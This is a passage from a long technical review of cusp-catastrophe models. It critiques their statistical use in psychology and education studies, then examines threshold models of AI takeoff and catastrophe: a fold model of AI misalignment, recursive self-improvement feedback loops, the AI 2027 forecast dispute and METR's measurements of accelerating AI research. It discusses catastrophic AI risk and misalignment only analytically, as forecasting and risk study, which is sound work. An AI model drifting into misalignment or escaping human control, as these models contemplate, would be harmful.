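The method works well on data that meet its assumptions. The psychologist Han van der Maas demonstrates this in the Santa Fe Institute's *Transitions in complex systems* with 1,000 cases simulated from a known cusp. The fit estimated weights of 3 and 4 as 3.11 and 4.40, and its estimates of two weights that should have been zero were too small to distinguish from zero. The method is less reliable on small samples. *Stochastic Catastrophe Theory Applications in the Social Sciences*, a student thesis by Cernevicius (2022), cites simulations by P. A. I. Hartelman in which it took hundreds of cases to recover the weights reliably,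 and the estimates were still biased. Cernevicius also found that the fitting procedure sometimes settled on a wrong solution even when it started near the right one.

### What the cusp has to beat

Cobb suggested three conditions for accepting a cusp. The cusp should fit much better than a straight line, the important weights should differ from zero, and at least 10 per cent of cases should lie where two stable states are possible.

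Beating a straight line proves little, because a straight line fits any steep or curved response badly. Hartelman therefore proposed comparing the cusp with the S-shaped curve

x = 1/(1 + e^(−a/b²)),

which can be as steep as the data require but never has two stable states. Researchers usually compare the models by the Bayesian information criterion, the score that Barunik and his colleagues used for stock market crashes. If two models were equally plausible beforehand, a lead of 10 points makes the better one roughly 150 times as probable as the other. Both may still be wrong.

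The usual comparison puts even the S-shaped curve at a disadvantage, because both it and the straight line assume the same bell-shaped scatter around the predicted value for everybody, while the cusp's density can change its width. With a = 0, for example, raising b from −1 to 0 increases the standard deviation of x from 0.68 to 0.82, and the density keeps a single peak throughout. So if people's answers simply become more varied as some measured variable rises, the cusp can fit better than either curve, and the software can report that variable as a splitting factor, although nobody has a second stable state. A fairer comparison would include a regression whose scatter can vary and a model with two kinds of people.

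The share of variation that a cusp "explains" is an even worse guide. Where the cusp has two humps, the package by default predicts the one nearer to the person's actual answer, so the prediction depends on that answer and the share can come out too high. It can also come out too low. In 50 cases that Grasman and colleagues simulated from a cusp, the S-shaped curve explained 85 per cent of the variation and the cusp only 78 per cent. The information criterion gave the correct result, with a lower (better) score for the cusp, 117 against 127.

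### Two methods that reward the wrong answers

Cobb's early software was unstable and hard to use, so many researchers chose other methods. The psychologist Stephen Guastello measured each person twice and used ordinary regression to predict the change, x₂ − x₁, from x₁³, bx₁ and a.

This produces false positives because x₁ appears on both sides of the equation. If x₁ and x₂ are unrelated random numbers, each with a variance of 1, their difference has a variance of 2, and x₁ accounts for half of it. Ralph Alexander and colleagues pointed out in 1992 that the regression could therefore explain up to 50 per cent of the variation in random data. Guastello replied by reporting 55 per cent for random numbers, and 99 per cent when he constructed the control variables to produce a good fit. He argued from chaos theory that the random numbers did follow a cusp. Grasman and colleagues call this interpretation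 misguided, and they seem right, because passing a test that random numbers can also pass is not evidence for a cusp. They accept that the regression can work if something first pushes many systems well away from equilibrium and the researcher then watches them return.

GEMCAT, which Terence Oliva and colleagues introduced in 1987, chooses weights that bring a + bx − x³ as close to zero as possible. But that expression is zero at unstable equilibria as well as stable ones, so the method can favour observations that should be rare under a cusp model. With a = 0 and b = 3, a person at the unstable equilibrium x = 0 counts as a perfect fit, while one at x = 1.5, near a stable equilibrium, adds a squared error of 1.27. Of the 50 artificial cases that Oliva and colleagues used to demonstrate the method, 11 were at unstable equilibria. A later version improved the significance tests but kept the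 same fitting principle.

### One hump or two?

Cobb's method avoids this mistake, but its results depend on the scale of x. Under Thom's theorem, a modeller can stretch the scale smoothly without changing the catastrophe. Stretching the scale can change the number of humps in a density, however, because it spreads observations out in some places and crowds them together in others.

Suppose ability is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and a person of ability z answers a fraction 1/(1 + e^(−z)) of test questions correctly. The distribution of ability has one peak, but the distribution of test scores has two, near 0.02 and 0.98, each almost twice as high as the density at 0.5. A researcher may therefore find two states when analysing the test scores but will find only one when analysing the same people's ability.

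Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Transformation* (2005). They multiply the density at each value of x by the strength of the noise there, which gives a function that stays the same however one stretches the scale. They estimate this function by counting how often the state crosses each level. Stretching the scale moves the levels but doesn't change the number of crossings. The remedy needs a record of the same system over time, which most psychological studies do not have.

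### Hysteresis in the laboratory

Experiments on perception come closest to the tests physicists can run, because the experimenter controls the picture exactly and can change it in either direction as often as needed.

In the motion quartet, two lights flash at opposite corners of a rectangle, then two flash at the other corners. People see the lights move vertically or horizontally, usually along the shorter path. The normal factor is the rectangle's height divided by its width. The psychologists Annemie Ploeger, van der Maas and Hartelman gradually raised and lowered this ratio in *Stochastic catastrophe analysis of switches in the perception of apparent motion* (2002), and found that the perceived motion switched at different ratios on the way up and on the way down.

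Slow answers could produce the same gap, as slow reactions could for the territorial fish. The experimenters ruled this out by stopping the display at different ratios on different trials and asking for a report only after it had stopped. Without hysteresis, a display that stops at 1.05 should look the same whether the ratio had been rising or falling.

The study included a second experiment based on contrast in brightness. A cusp with hysteresis should also show divergence, so the researchers varied a possible splitting factor in both experiments, and the results supported this prediction. Only 16 people took part in total, but an experimenter can test each person many times, and comparing people with themselves removes the problem of differences between individuals, such as bold and timid dogs.

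Perception does not always behave this way. Liaci, Fischer and colleagues, in *Positive and negative hysteresis effects*, studied geometric figures and ambiguous facial expressions, including the Mona Lisa's. In negative hysteresis, perception switches before the picture reaches the midpoint rather than after it. Neither the delay rule nor Maxwell's convention produces an early switch, so a plain cusp can't explain it without some added mechanism, such as the visual system becoming less responsive to what it has just seen.

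Gilles Dutilh and colleagues tested the inaccessible middle in 2011. They suspected that people making quick choices either answer carefully and get nearly 100 per cent right, or guess and get 50 per cent right. They asked people to decide whether strings of letters were words, and rewarded them for getting as close as possible to 75 per cent. A rival theory held that people could do this by settling for slightly less evidence before each answer. Instead, participants alternated between careful answers and fast guesses. That alone could have been just an easy way to average 75 per cent, but participants still alternated when later instructions told them to settle for slightly less evidence on each answer. This is strong evidence for two states, obtained without fitting a cusp.

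### Attitudes that nobody saw change

Attitudes are much harder to control than pictures. In a cusp model of attitudes, information is the normal factor and involvement is the splitting factor. Uninvolved people shift their opinion a little with each new argument, while involved people resist for a long time and then may switch sides.

Van der Maas, Kolstein and van der Pligt (2003), in *Sudden Transitions in Attitudes*, tested this on a survey of about 3,000 Dutch people. One question asked how strongly respondents agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that the government must force companies to share profits with workers as much as with shareholders. They analysed 1,387 of the answers, with left-right political orientation as the main normal factor and a 12-item scale of political involvement as the splitting factor. Grasman and colleagues repeated the analysis and got nearly identical results.

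| Model | Bayesian information criterion (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 4,018.5 |
| S-shaped curve | 3,985.9 |
| Cusp | 3,660.4 |

The cusp fits the data much better than the competing models. Yet in the repeated analysis only 52 of the 1,387 respondents, fewer than 4 per cent, fell in the region where two attitudes could be stable, which fails Cobb's 10 per cent rule. Grasman and colleagues consider the rule somewhat arbitrary and prefer the comparison with the S-shaped curve, but the low figure still matters because it means that most of the cusp's advantage must come from how well it describes people who, according to the model itself, have only one stable attitude. Its flexible density may simply fit lopsided answers on a five-point scale better than a bell curve does.

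An older data set shows the expected pattern more clearly. In 1949 the sociologist Samuel Stouffer and colleagues published data on attitudes to demobilisation and on how strongly respondents felt about their answers. The distribution of answers had one peak among people with weak feelings and two among people with strong feelings. When van der Maas fitted a cusp to the data, strength of feeling affected only the splitting factor. But people who feel strongly are likely to choose answers near the ends of the scale, so the two questions partly measure the same thing.

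Neither data set records anyone changing their mind. Both are consistent with involved people jumping from one attitude to another, but they are equally consistent with those people taking a side early and keeping it for life.

### Disorder in the classroom

Education researchers have recently used the package on large surveys. *The detrimental effects of student-disordered behavior at school* takes engagement with reading as the state, enjoyment of reading as the normal factor and classroom disorder as the splitting factor. The penalties in the published scores imply a sample of about 2,780 students. The Bayesian information criterion was 11,704 for the straight line, 11,593 for the S-shaped curve and 7,029 for the cusp. More disorder went with a higher b, which the researchers interpreted as sudden and unpredictable changes in engagement.

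The survey supports a weaker conclusion. If some students in noisy classrooms stop reading and others keep reading, engagement will vary more there, and b can rise without any student changing suddenly.

The units also need to be checked before a lead of more than 4,500 points is convincing. With 2,780 students, measuring the outcome on a scale half as wide lowers the criterion by about 3,850 points without improving the fit. The models can therefore be compared only if they all describe the outcome in the same units, but the package rescales the outcome when it fits a cusp.

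*Aberrant Responding in Hypothesis Testing*, a 2025 study, faces the problem of scatter more directly. It models students' feelings of safety at school, with student-teacher relations as the normal factor and aberrant responding, meaning inconsistent patterns of answers, as the splitting factor. Careless answers are scattered almost by definition, so a fitted cusp can easily make poor data look like a second state.

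Applied researchers now use stricter conditions than Cobb's. *The effect of school size and class size on school preparedness* requires the cusp to fit better than both the straight line and the logistic curve, and checks for two humps in the region where the model predicts them. The June 2026 build of Grasman's package, described in *Cusp-Catastrophe Model Fitting Using Maximum Likelihood*, still offers the logistic comparison. These conditions are harder to meet, but a survey that questions each student once can meet them all without any evidence of a jump.

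### Following people over time

Van der Maas argues that better tests and Cobb's method have answered most of Zahler and Sussmann's criticisms. He also says they were inconsistent in calling the models both false and unfalsifiable. He is right that psychologists can now test a cusp model against other models and reject it. He reconsidered his own hypothesis after repeatedly failing to find two convincing humps in children's arithmetic scores. But his claim that most of the criticisms have been answered holds better for the perception experiments than for the surveys, because data collected at a single moment cannot show a jump, hysteresis or the order of events. With such data, the modeller must also assume that everyone has the same potential function and differs only in the measured controls.

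Grasman and colleagues themselves say that a good fit is unconvincing without both separate evidence of features such as hysteresis and a theoretical reason to expect a potential function. Cernevicius complains that most applications outside engineering and physics only show that the cusp fits better than the alternative models, and make no usable predictions.

Repeated measurements can reveal a jump but may not reveal its cause. Van der Maas analyses weekly depression scores from a patient who was gradually coming off antidepressants, on a schedule that neither the patient nor the researchers knew. The scores rose abruptly around week 18, and a statistical test indicated that the rise was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005). However, a steep but smooth response to the dose would look the same as a jump caused by a cusp. To tell them apart, the researchers would have to hold the dose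 constant halfway through the change. The symptoms would then stay at an intermediate level if the response was smooth, but keep getting worse if there was a cusp. Testing for hysteresis would mean slowly raising the dose again. Both experiments would be hard to justify on a sick person.

A safer idea is to watch for warning signs before a jump. As a hollow becomes shallower, the state takes longer to recover from a small push. In the cusp with b = 3, recovery in the left-hand state takes about five times as long at a = 1.9 as at a = 0, and the jump comes at a = 2. Van der Maas would love to predict relapses this way but doubts that it works yet, because a useful warning must avoid both false alarms and missed relapses, which is difficult even in simulations.

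Cobb's method assumes independent observations, so it does not suit repeated measurements of one person. Chow, Witkiewitz and colleagues offered an alternative in *The cusp catastrophe model as cross-sectional and longitudinal mixture structural equation models* (2015). Their models sort observations into separate states and allow people to switch between them over time. Cernevicius notes that these models imitate only the basic features of a cusp, but they may be enough for a psychologist who mainly wants to know when people switch.

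Ecologists also lack long records, and *Reconstructing ecological community dynamics from limited observations* (2025) describes a method for combining many short ones. The method estimates how strongly the system pulls the state in each direction and how strong the noise is, then calculates how long the state is likely to stay where it is before crossing a tipping point. The researchers tested it on simulated cusps, some with one stable state and some with two, so they could compare the estimates with the true values. Estimates that fitted the same data sometimes put the tipping point in very different places. To show the uncertainty in the waiting time, the researchers kept only the estimates that agreed with the average about where the tipping point was. The resulting range therefore leaves out uncertainty about the tipping point's location, and that location is often what a psychologist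 or doctor would most want to know.

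## Threshold models of AI takeoff and AI catastrophe

A psychologist who is unsure where a tipping point lies can study more people who have crossed one. Nobody can do this for an AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, because no takeoff has finished. Researchers have still built threshold models of takeoff and of AI catastrophes. Some of these models include measured values, while others use only symbols with no values assigned.

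### A fold for AI risk

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) contains the most direct descendant of Zeeman's models. The state variable x might be an AI system's internal state or its degree of misalignment, meaning how far its aims depart from what people intended. The control might be computing power, data, "agenticness" or the strength of attacks on the system's safeguards. Perrier says the choice of control is open, so this model, like the war model, has no scale on either axis.

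In the model, an AI system stays in a safe state near x = 0 while the control parameter is below a critical value. Above that value, the safe state vanishes and the system jumps to a distant state, causing a large loss. Perrier argues that the chance of an extreme loss is then almost the same as the chance of crossing the threshold. If true, this would be very useful, because a regulator can measure compute but has no record of past AI catastrophes to count.

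The mathematics does not support the argument. The working example is V = x³ − cx, where c is the control measured from its critical value. The slope of V is 3x² − c. When c is negative, the slope is positive everywhere, so there is no equilibrium where the argument requires a safe state. When c is positive, V has a minimum at x = √(c/3), so a stable state appears at the threshold instead of disappearing. Reversing the sign of c makes the safe state vanish at the threshold, but leaves no other stable state for the system to move to.

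Perrier also uses the square-root law for the state the system reaches after the jump. The law gives x = 0.1 at c = 0.03 and x = 0.01 at c = 0.0003, so by this law a system that has only just crossed the threshold has hardly moved, and the loss is tiny. As with the strut, finding a distant state that the system jumps to would require the full potential.

The main theorem has a related problem. It assumes that a loss above y occurs when c exceeds a certain margin, and that this margin shrinks to zero as y grows. But if the loss equals x, the square-root law makes the margin grow in proportion to y². Perrier mentions another possible law, in which the new state is infinitely far away at the threshold and gets closer as c rises, although no fold has such a state. Under that law the margin shrinks, but a loss above y requires c to be inside the margin, so the probability of that loss still falls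 to zero as y grows.

The paper concludes that losses have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme losses are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. This result comes from the assumed distribution of c. Suppose the loss is √c, so that a loss above y requires c to be above y². If c has an exponential distribution, exceeding z with probability e^(−z), then the loss exceeds y with probability e^(−y²), which is a very thin tail. If c instead exceeds z with probability 1/z, for z of at least 1, then the loss exceeds y with probability 1/y², which is a heavy tail.

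| Loss above | Exponential control | Heavy-tailed control |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 4 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,100 | 1 in 9 |
| 5 | 1 in 72 billion | 1 in 25 |

Both columns use the same fold. Perrier says that the control needs a suitable distribution, but that requires already knowing how often extreme values of the control occur. The paper has no data on this and gives no reason to think that misalignment moves downhill on any potential. Training pushes a neural network downhill on a measure of its errors, but that is a different quantity, and jumps during training need separate evidence.

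*A Unified Framework for Single- and Double-Fold Tipping* (2026) handles the fold correctly. Its state X is an idealised AI capability, which the paper says nobody has calibrated against real systems, and its control F stands for growing inputs such as compute and investment. With two of its constants set to 1, the equation is

dX/dt = F − X(1 − X)(1 − qX).

If q is 0, the low state vanishes when F reaches 0.25, and X then goes to infinity in finite time. If q is 0.1, the low state vanishes at F = 0.24, and X settles near 10. Before the fold, the two versions are hard to tell apart. At F = 0.2, the low state is 0.28 in one and 0.29 in the other. Even a perfect record of slow progress up to the threshold would therefore be a poor basis for predicting where the jump ends.

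### When does AI research sustain itself?

The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, so AI could start to speed up its own progress before such a machine exists. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when this help is enough for progress to keep accelerating even if human staff and computing power stop growing.

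Their model is a loop in which more capable AI adds to research effort, more research effort improves algorithmic efficiency, and better efficiency produces more capable AI. Improved algorithmic efficiency means that training a model to a given standard takes less compute. The researchers measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many standard tests. They multiply the strengths of the links to find the strength of the whole loop, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1.

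| Quantity | Value used | Evidence | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold a year | A 2024 study of language models | Other estimates run from 1.5-fold to 10-fold |
| Growth in research inputs | 3-fold a year | Staff grew 2- to 3-fold and chips 3.3-fold | No data on spending to run AI systems as researchers |
| ECI points from 1% more efficiency | 0.065 | ECI scores and training compute across models | Assumes better algorithms act just like more compute |
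| Extra research effort per ECI point | 9% | A survey of engineers at the AI company Anthropic | "Almost no evidence" for the exact quantity |

The first two rows imply that 1 per cent more research effort eventually gives 1 per cent more efficiency. Combined with the third row, this gives a critical value of about 15 per cent, which is how much one ECI point must add to research effort to lead to another whole point.

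The 9 per cent figure is a rough estimate. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 ECI points, and its engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, compounded. At that rate each point leads to about 0.6 of another, which leads to 0.36 of another, and so on. The total is 2.5 points, so the loop makes progress much faster but does not keep it accelerating.

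Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems and employs Cunningham, surveyed technical workers and got estimates of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4 per cent a point. The critical value is just as uncertain, and published estimates of one input, the growth of algorithmic efficiency, differ enough to change whether the loop is self-sustaining. If efficiency grows 10-fold a year and everything else stays the same, the critical value falls from 15 to about 7 per cent, and the loop is already self-sustaining at 9 per cent. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold, the critical value rises to about 18 per cent.

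The loop is probably also getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

They also show how such an acceleration could stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes with equal costs, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 10 times as efficient makes training as a whole 1.8 times as efficient, and making it 100 times as efficient raises the overall gain only to 1.98 times. However much AI improves that process, overall efficiency cannot more than double, so the rapid progress would be brief.

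### A reproduction number for research

Epidemiologists describe an epidemic by its reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research:

R = χa/σ.

Here a is the amount by which better AI raises the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that gain that remains after testing, training and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. The effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1.

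Burtsev took the model's time scale from surveys of experts. One survey of 2,778 researchers gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, and another of 205 experts gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or broadly human-level AI. Burtsev therefore put AGI 24 years away if AI did not help with research. The experts presumably expected some help from AI, so the model may count part of that help's effect twice.

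Burtsev says openly that the four values of a, the strength of the feedback, were chosen to show different kinds of behaviour, not estimated from data. With the other values chosen for the model, χ is now 0.5 and σ is 2, so R today is a divided by 4.

| Feedback strength a | R today | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
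| 3 | 0.75 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The model cannot show whether AI research has crossed the critical value, because the modeller decides that by choosing a. It is better for showing how much depends on a. In the model, even feedback too weak to sustain itself brings superintelligence 22 years closer.

Crossing R = 1 is also quite unlike crossing a fold, because no stable state vanishes and the growth rate of a small improvement passes smoothly through zero. With R at 1.2, a half-year development cycle and research at the model's baseline pace, a small lead grows by only 1.6 per cent a year. There is no hysteresis, so the lead starts to fade as soon as R falls back below 1. In the model, R always falls back eventually, because progress gets harder as AI approaches a fixed frontier.

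### The scale of capability

Zeeman's critics complained that nobody could measure threat or cost. AI researchers have plenty of test scores, but no agreed scale for capability. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. If a program gains 100 Elo points a year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a factor of 1.8 each year.

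How capability is measured affects where Burtsev's threshold lies. In the simplest case, with no delay and a constant baseline, R is above 1 exactly when x is accelerating. If x rises at a steady pace, R is 1, but capability measured by e^x would be accelerating. Burtsev defines x through the falling cost of a fixed set of tasks, which is a proper definition, but a different set of tasks could move the threshold. Algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham and colleagues use, has a more natural scale because it is derived from amounts of compute.

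Some thresholds have no scale for measuring how close a model is to crossing them. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes that lasting self-improvement requires an AI system to form and use a sufficiently complete description of itself. The paper takes the idea of a threshold from John von Neumann, who thought that machines below a certain complexity could build only simpler machines. It says that current models have not crossed the threshold, but also that no single measure of a model's complexity exists.

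The choice of equation matters as much as the choice of scale. If capability A starts at 1 when t = 0 and grows according to dA/dt = A², it reaches infinity at t = 1. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that an AI system needs time to design, train and test its successor. Suppose each cycle takes one unit of time and adds A² to A. Capability then goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, but it never becomes infinite. It could reach infinity in a finite time only if the cycles shortened quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into that time, which no real laboratory could manage.

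### The dispute over AI 2027

The best-known dispute over AI forecasts centred on a curve that reaches infinity. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. A supplement estimated when AI would match the best human programmers. One of its methods extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group as later calling this measure the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

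The forecasters gave considerable weight to a faster-than-exponential curve, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the whole infinite series of doublings takes 40 months, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon at that point.

In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal objected in a long critique that the curve had little justification, fitted METR's earlier data badly and reached infinity at nearly the same date wherever it started. If the target is a horizon of 1,000 hours and the first doubling takes 4 months, an AI with a one-hour horizon reaches the target in 26 months on the forecasters' curve, and an AI with a one-second horizon reaches it in 36. If every doubling took 4 months, they would need 40 and 87 months. On the forecasters' curve, starting with a horizon 3,600 times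 shorter delays the target by only 10 months, so the forecast depends far more on the shape of the curve than on what AI can do now.

The critique also showed that several different curves could fit the past data and still give very different forecasts. Slightly different values for the 10 per cent can also fit the data and give very different forecasts.

| Each doubling is shorter by | Time for three doublings | Time until the horizon is infinite |
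|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.0 months | never |
| 5% | 11.4 months | 80 months |
| 10% | 10.8 months | 40 months |
| 15% | 10.3 months | 27 months |

After three doublings, the four curves differ by less than two months. Noisy measurements would not be enough to tell them apart, even though one becomes infinite in just over two years and another never does.

Eli Lifland, who led the work on the timelines, accepted some of the corrections and revised the model, but defended the shape of the curve. An AI has an infinite time horizon if it can complete at least half of all tasks of any length, which does not require infinite ability. An AI that matches skilled people at everything would meet this condition. If that happens on a definite date, the horizon must double infinitely many times before then, so the doublings must get shorter. Lifland also argued that going from one-year to two-year tasks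 may take fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

The first argument is sound, but it does not show when the doubling times start to shorten or by how much. Those two numbers determine the forecast, and the forecasters chose them by judgement. In December 2025 the group released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. The revision settled the matter only briefly, because the next year's data came in fast.

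### What METR found in November 2026

METR's first data, released in March 2025, showed time horizons doubling about every 7 months from 2019 onwards, or growing 3.3-fold a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 10-fold growth a year. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks.

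The trend is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One reason the horizons are uncertain is that very long tasks are expensive to test on people. In January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

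METR staff also spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic, where they compared the company's progress since October 2025 with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that other ways of analysing the tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively guesses that AI's help with research caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

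Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges that this puts progress several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. The forecasters' critics were right that the curve had weak support in 2025, but so far progress has been closer to the forecast than to a 7-month doubling time. This is some evidence for the forecasters' judgement, but weaker evidence for their curve, because other curves also predict fast progress in 2026.

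Both METR studies rely heavily on tasks with clear answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Cunningham and colleagues account for this by distinguishing the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The narrow abilities could speed up their own improvement for some time while the broad ones grew at an ordinary pace.

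### Why a steeper trend is not yet a jump

When the doubling time drops from 7 months to 3.6, the horizon starts growing faster from its current value, whereas at a fold the state itself jumps to a new value.

Individual releases can look like jumps. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, and the measured horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12. That is a factor of 2.4, whereas a doubling time of 3.6 months would predict a factor of 1.6. But METR's upper limit for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its central estimate, so much of the apparent jump could be measurement error. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* had used the earlier trend to forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, then judged this too low when Opus 4.6 appeared. The 27 hours that METR measured in November is close to the original forecast, although it comes from a newer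 set of tasks.

A single change could also have made the trend steeper. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures sped up around 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Companies train these models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. *METR time horizons* argued early in 2026 that growth would probably slow again once this kind of training took up a large share of the compute budget.

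The next few doublings should help to distinguish a one-off change from continuing acceleration. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, the doubling time will fall from 3.6 months to 2.1 after five more doublings, in a little over a year. If the change was a one-off, the doubling time will stay near 3.6 months or lengthen.

A doubling of the pace does not show that a loop is self-sustaining either. In the equations of Cunningham and colleagues, if each point of capability leads to G further points, where G is below 1, and staff and compute grow at steady rates, capability eventually grows 1/(1 − G) times as fast as it would without AI's help. At G = 0.5, it grows twice as fast and does not accelerate further. The speed-up that METR measured is therefore what a loop at half the critical strength would produce. It could also be the early part of a loop above the critical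 strength, and measuring the pace alone cannot distinguish the two. Burtsev makes the more general point that fast growth is neither necessary nor sufficient for a loop to sustain itself.

Davidson (2026), who models takeoffs, makes a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report*, taking METR's results as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A company can also cross a threshold it has set for itself without anything sudden happening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from them was low.

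### Why a smooth past does not rule one out

The cusp with b = 3 has a long smooth stretch before its jump. As a rises from −3 to 1, x rises only from −2.10 to −1.53. Extending a straight line through those two points gives an x of about −1.4 just after a passes 2, but the actual value is 2. The curve steepens before the jump, but mostly very late. Compared with its slope at a = −3, it is only about two and a half times as steep at a = 1 and nearly nine times as steep at a = 1.9.

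Past data can show that AI has not yet crossed a fold, which counts against models that put the jump in the range of compute or capability already reached. The data are weak evidence about whether a fold lies beyond that range. The smooth record so far does not support a later jump, because a model with no threshold would fit it equally well.

A forecaster therefore has to rely on causes. An engineer knows that a strut will snap, even if it has barely moved, because the equations contain a fold. A convincing case for a jump in AI would similarly need a known mechanism, such as a step in research that AI either can or cannot do, and measurements showing how close AI is to doing it.

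### What these models are good for

The strongest argument for a threshold model without fitted numbers is that it can turn a vague worry into a short list of quantities to measure. Davidson used one in this way within a week of METR's findings. The argument divides the feedback loop into three stages, in which better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's results made Davidson much more confident in the first stage and slightly more confident in the third. On the second, they counted against the view that a fixed supply of compute for experiments stops extra labour from helping at all. They did not show whether compute will become a bottleneck later, so more data on that question would be most useful.

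Some predictions of Burtsev's model don't depend on fitted numbers. In its simplest version, more money, staff or compute speeds up progress but leaves R unchanged, whereas shorter development cycles make a self-amplifying loop visible sooner. The model also implies that studying one company is not enough. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Neither laboratory's work would sustain itself alone, but together they have an R of 1.1. Policies on sharing research could therefore matter as much as the strength of any one laboratory's models.

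Cunningham and colleagues go furthest towards measurement. They name their variables, say which data exist for each and explain how to get the rest, much as Johnson and Lacher had asked of people applying catastrophe theory in 1983. They would like AI companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The best test would be to give randomly chosen research teams a more capable model and compare their output with that of other teams. A cheaper test would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

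Perrier's advice to monitor the control and keep it away from its critical value is harder to follow, because it leaves open what the control is and where the critical value lies. Someone who followed it by limiting compute might limit the wrong thing.

AI companies already hold much of the data that the self-improvement models require. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Researchers at both organisations had access to that evidence but were still significantly uncertain about how to interpret it.

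## Sudden changes during the training of neural networks

Nobody knows what potential, if any, an AI takeoff follows. The training of a single neural network is an easier case because the people who run it choose the function that training reduces. This function, called the loss, measures the network's error on its training examples. The state is the full list of the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights by a small amount in a direction that lowers the loss. A researcher can calculate the loss for any set of weights, as an engineer can calculate the potential energy of a strut in any position.

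Developmental interpretability is the study of how structure forms inside a network during training. One of its main papers, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), cites Thom's 1972 book and Waddington's work on development as motivation. The field takes most of its mathematics from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models with degenerate best fits, where the parameters can change without changing the predictions.

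### Flat directions in the loss

Neural networks have many such directions. With a common type of artificial neuron, doubling the weights that lead into it and halving those that lead out leaves the network's output unchanged. The lowest points of the loss therefore form level valleys. Thom's list does not cover these valleys. They are not typical in the sense of the theorem, because the slightest tilt would give a valley's floor a single lowest point.

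Singular learning theory measures how degenerate a best fit is by its local learning coefficient, λ. Near the best fit, the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill a volume that shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε goes to zero. The table shows this for a network with only two weights, u and v.

| Loss near the minimum | λ | Area remaining when ε falls 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
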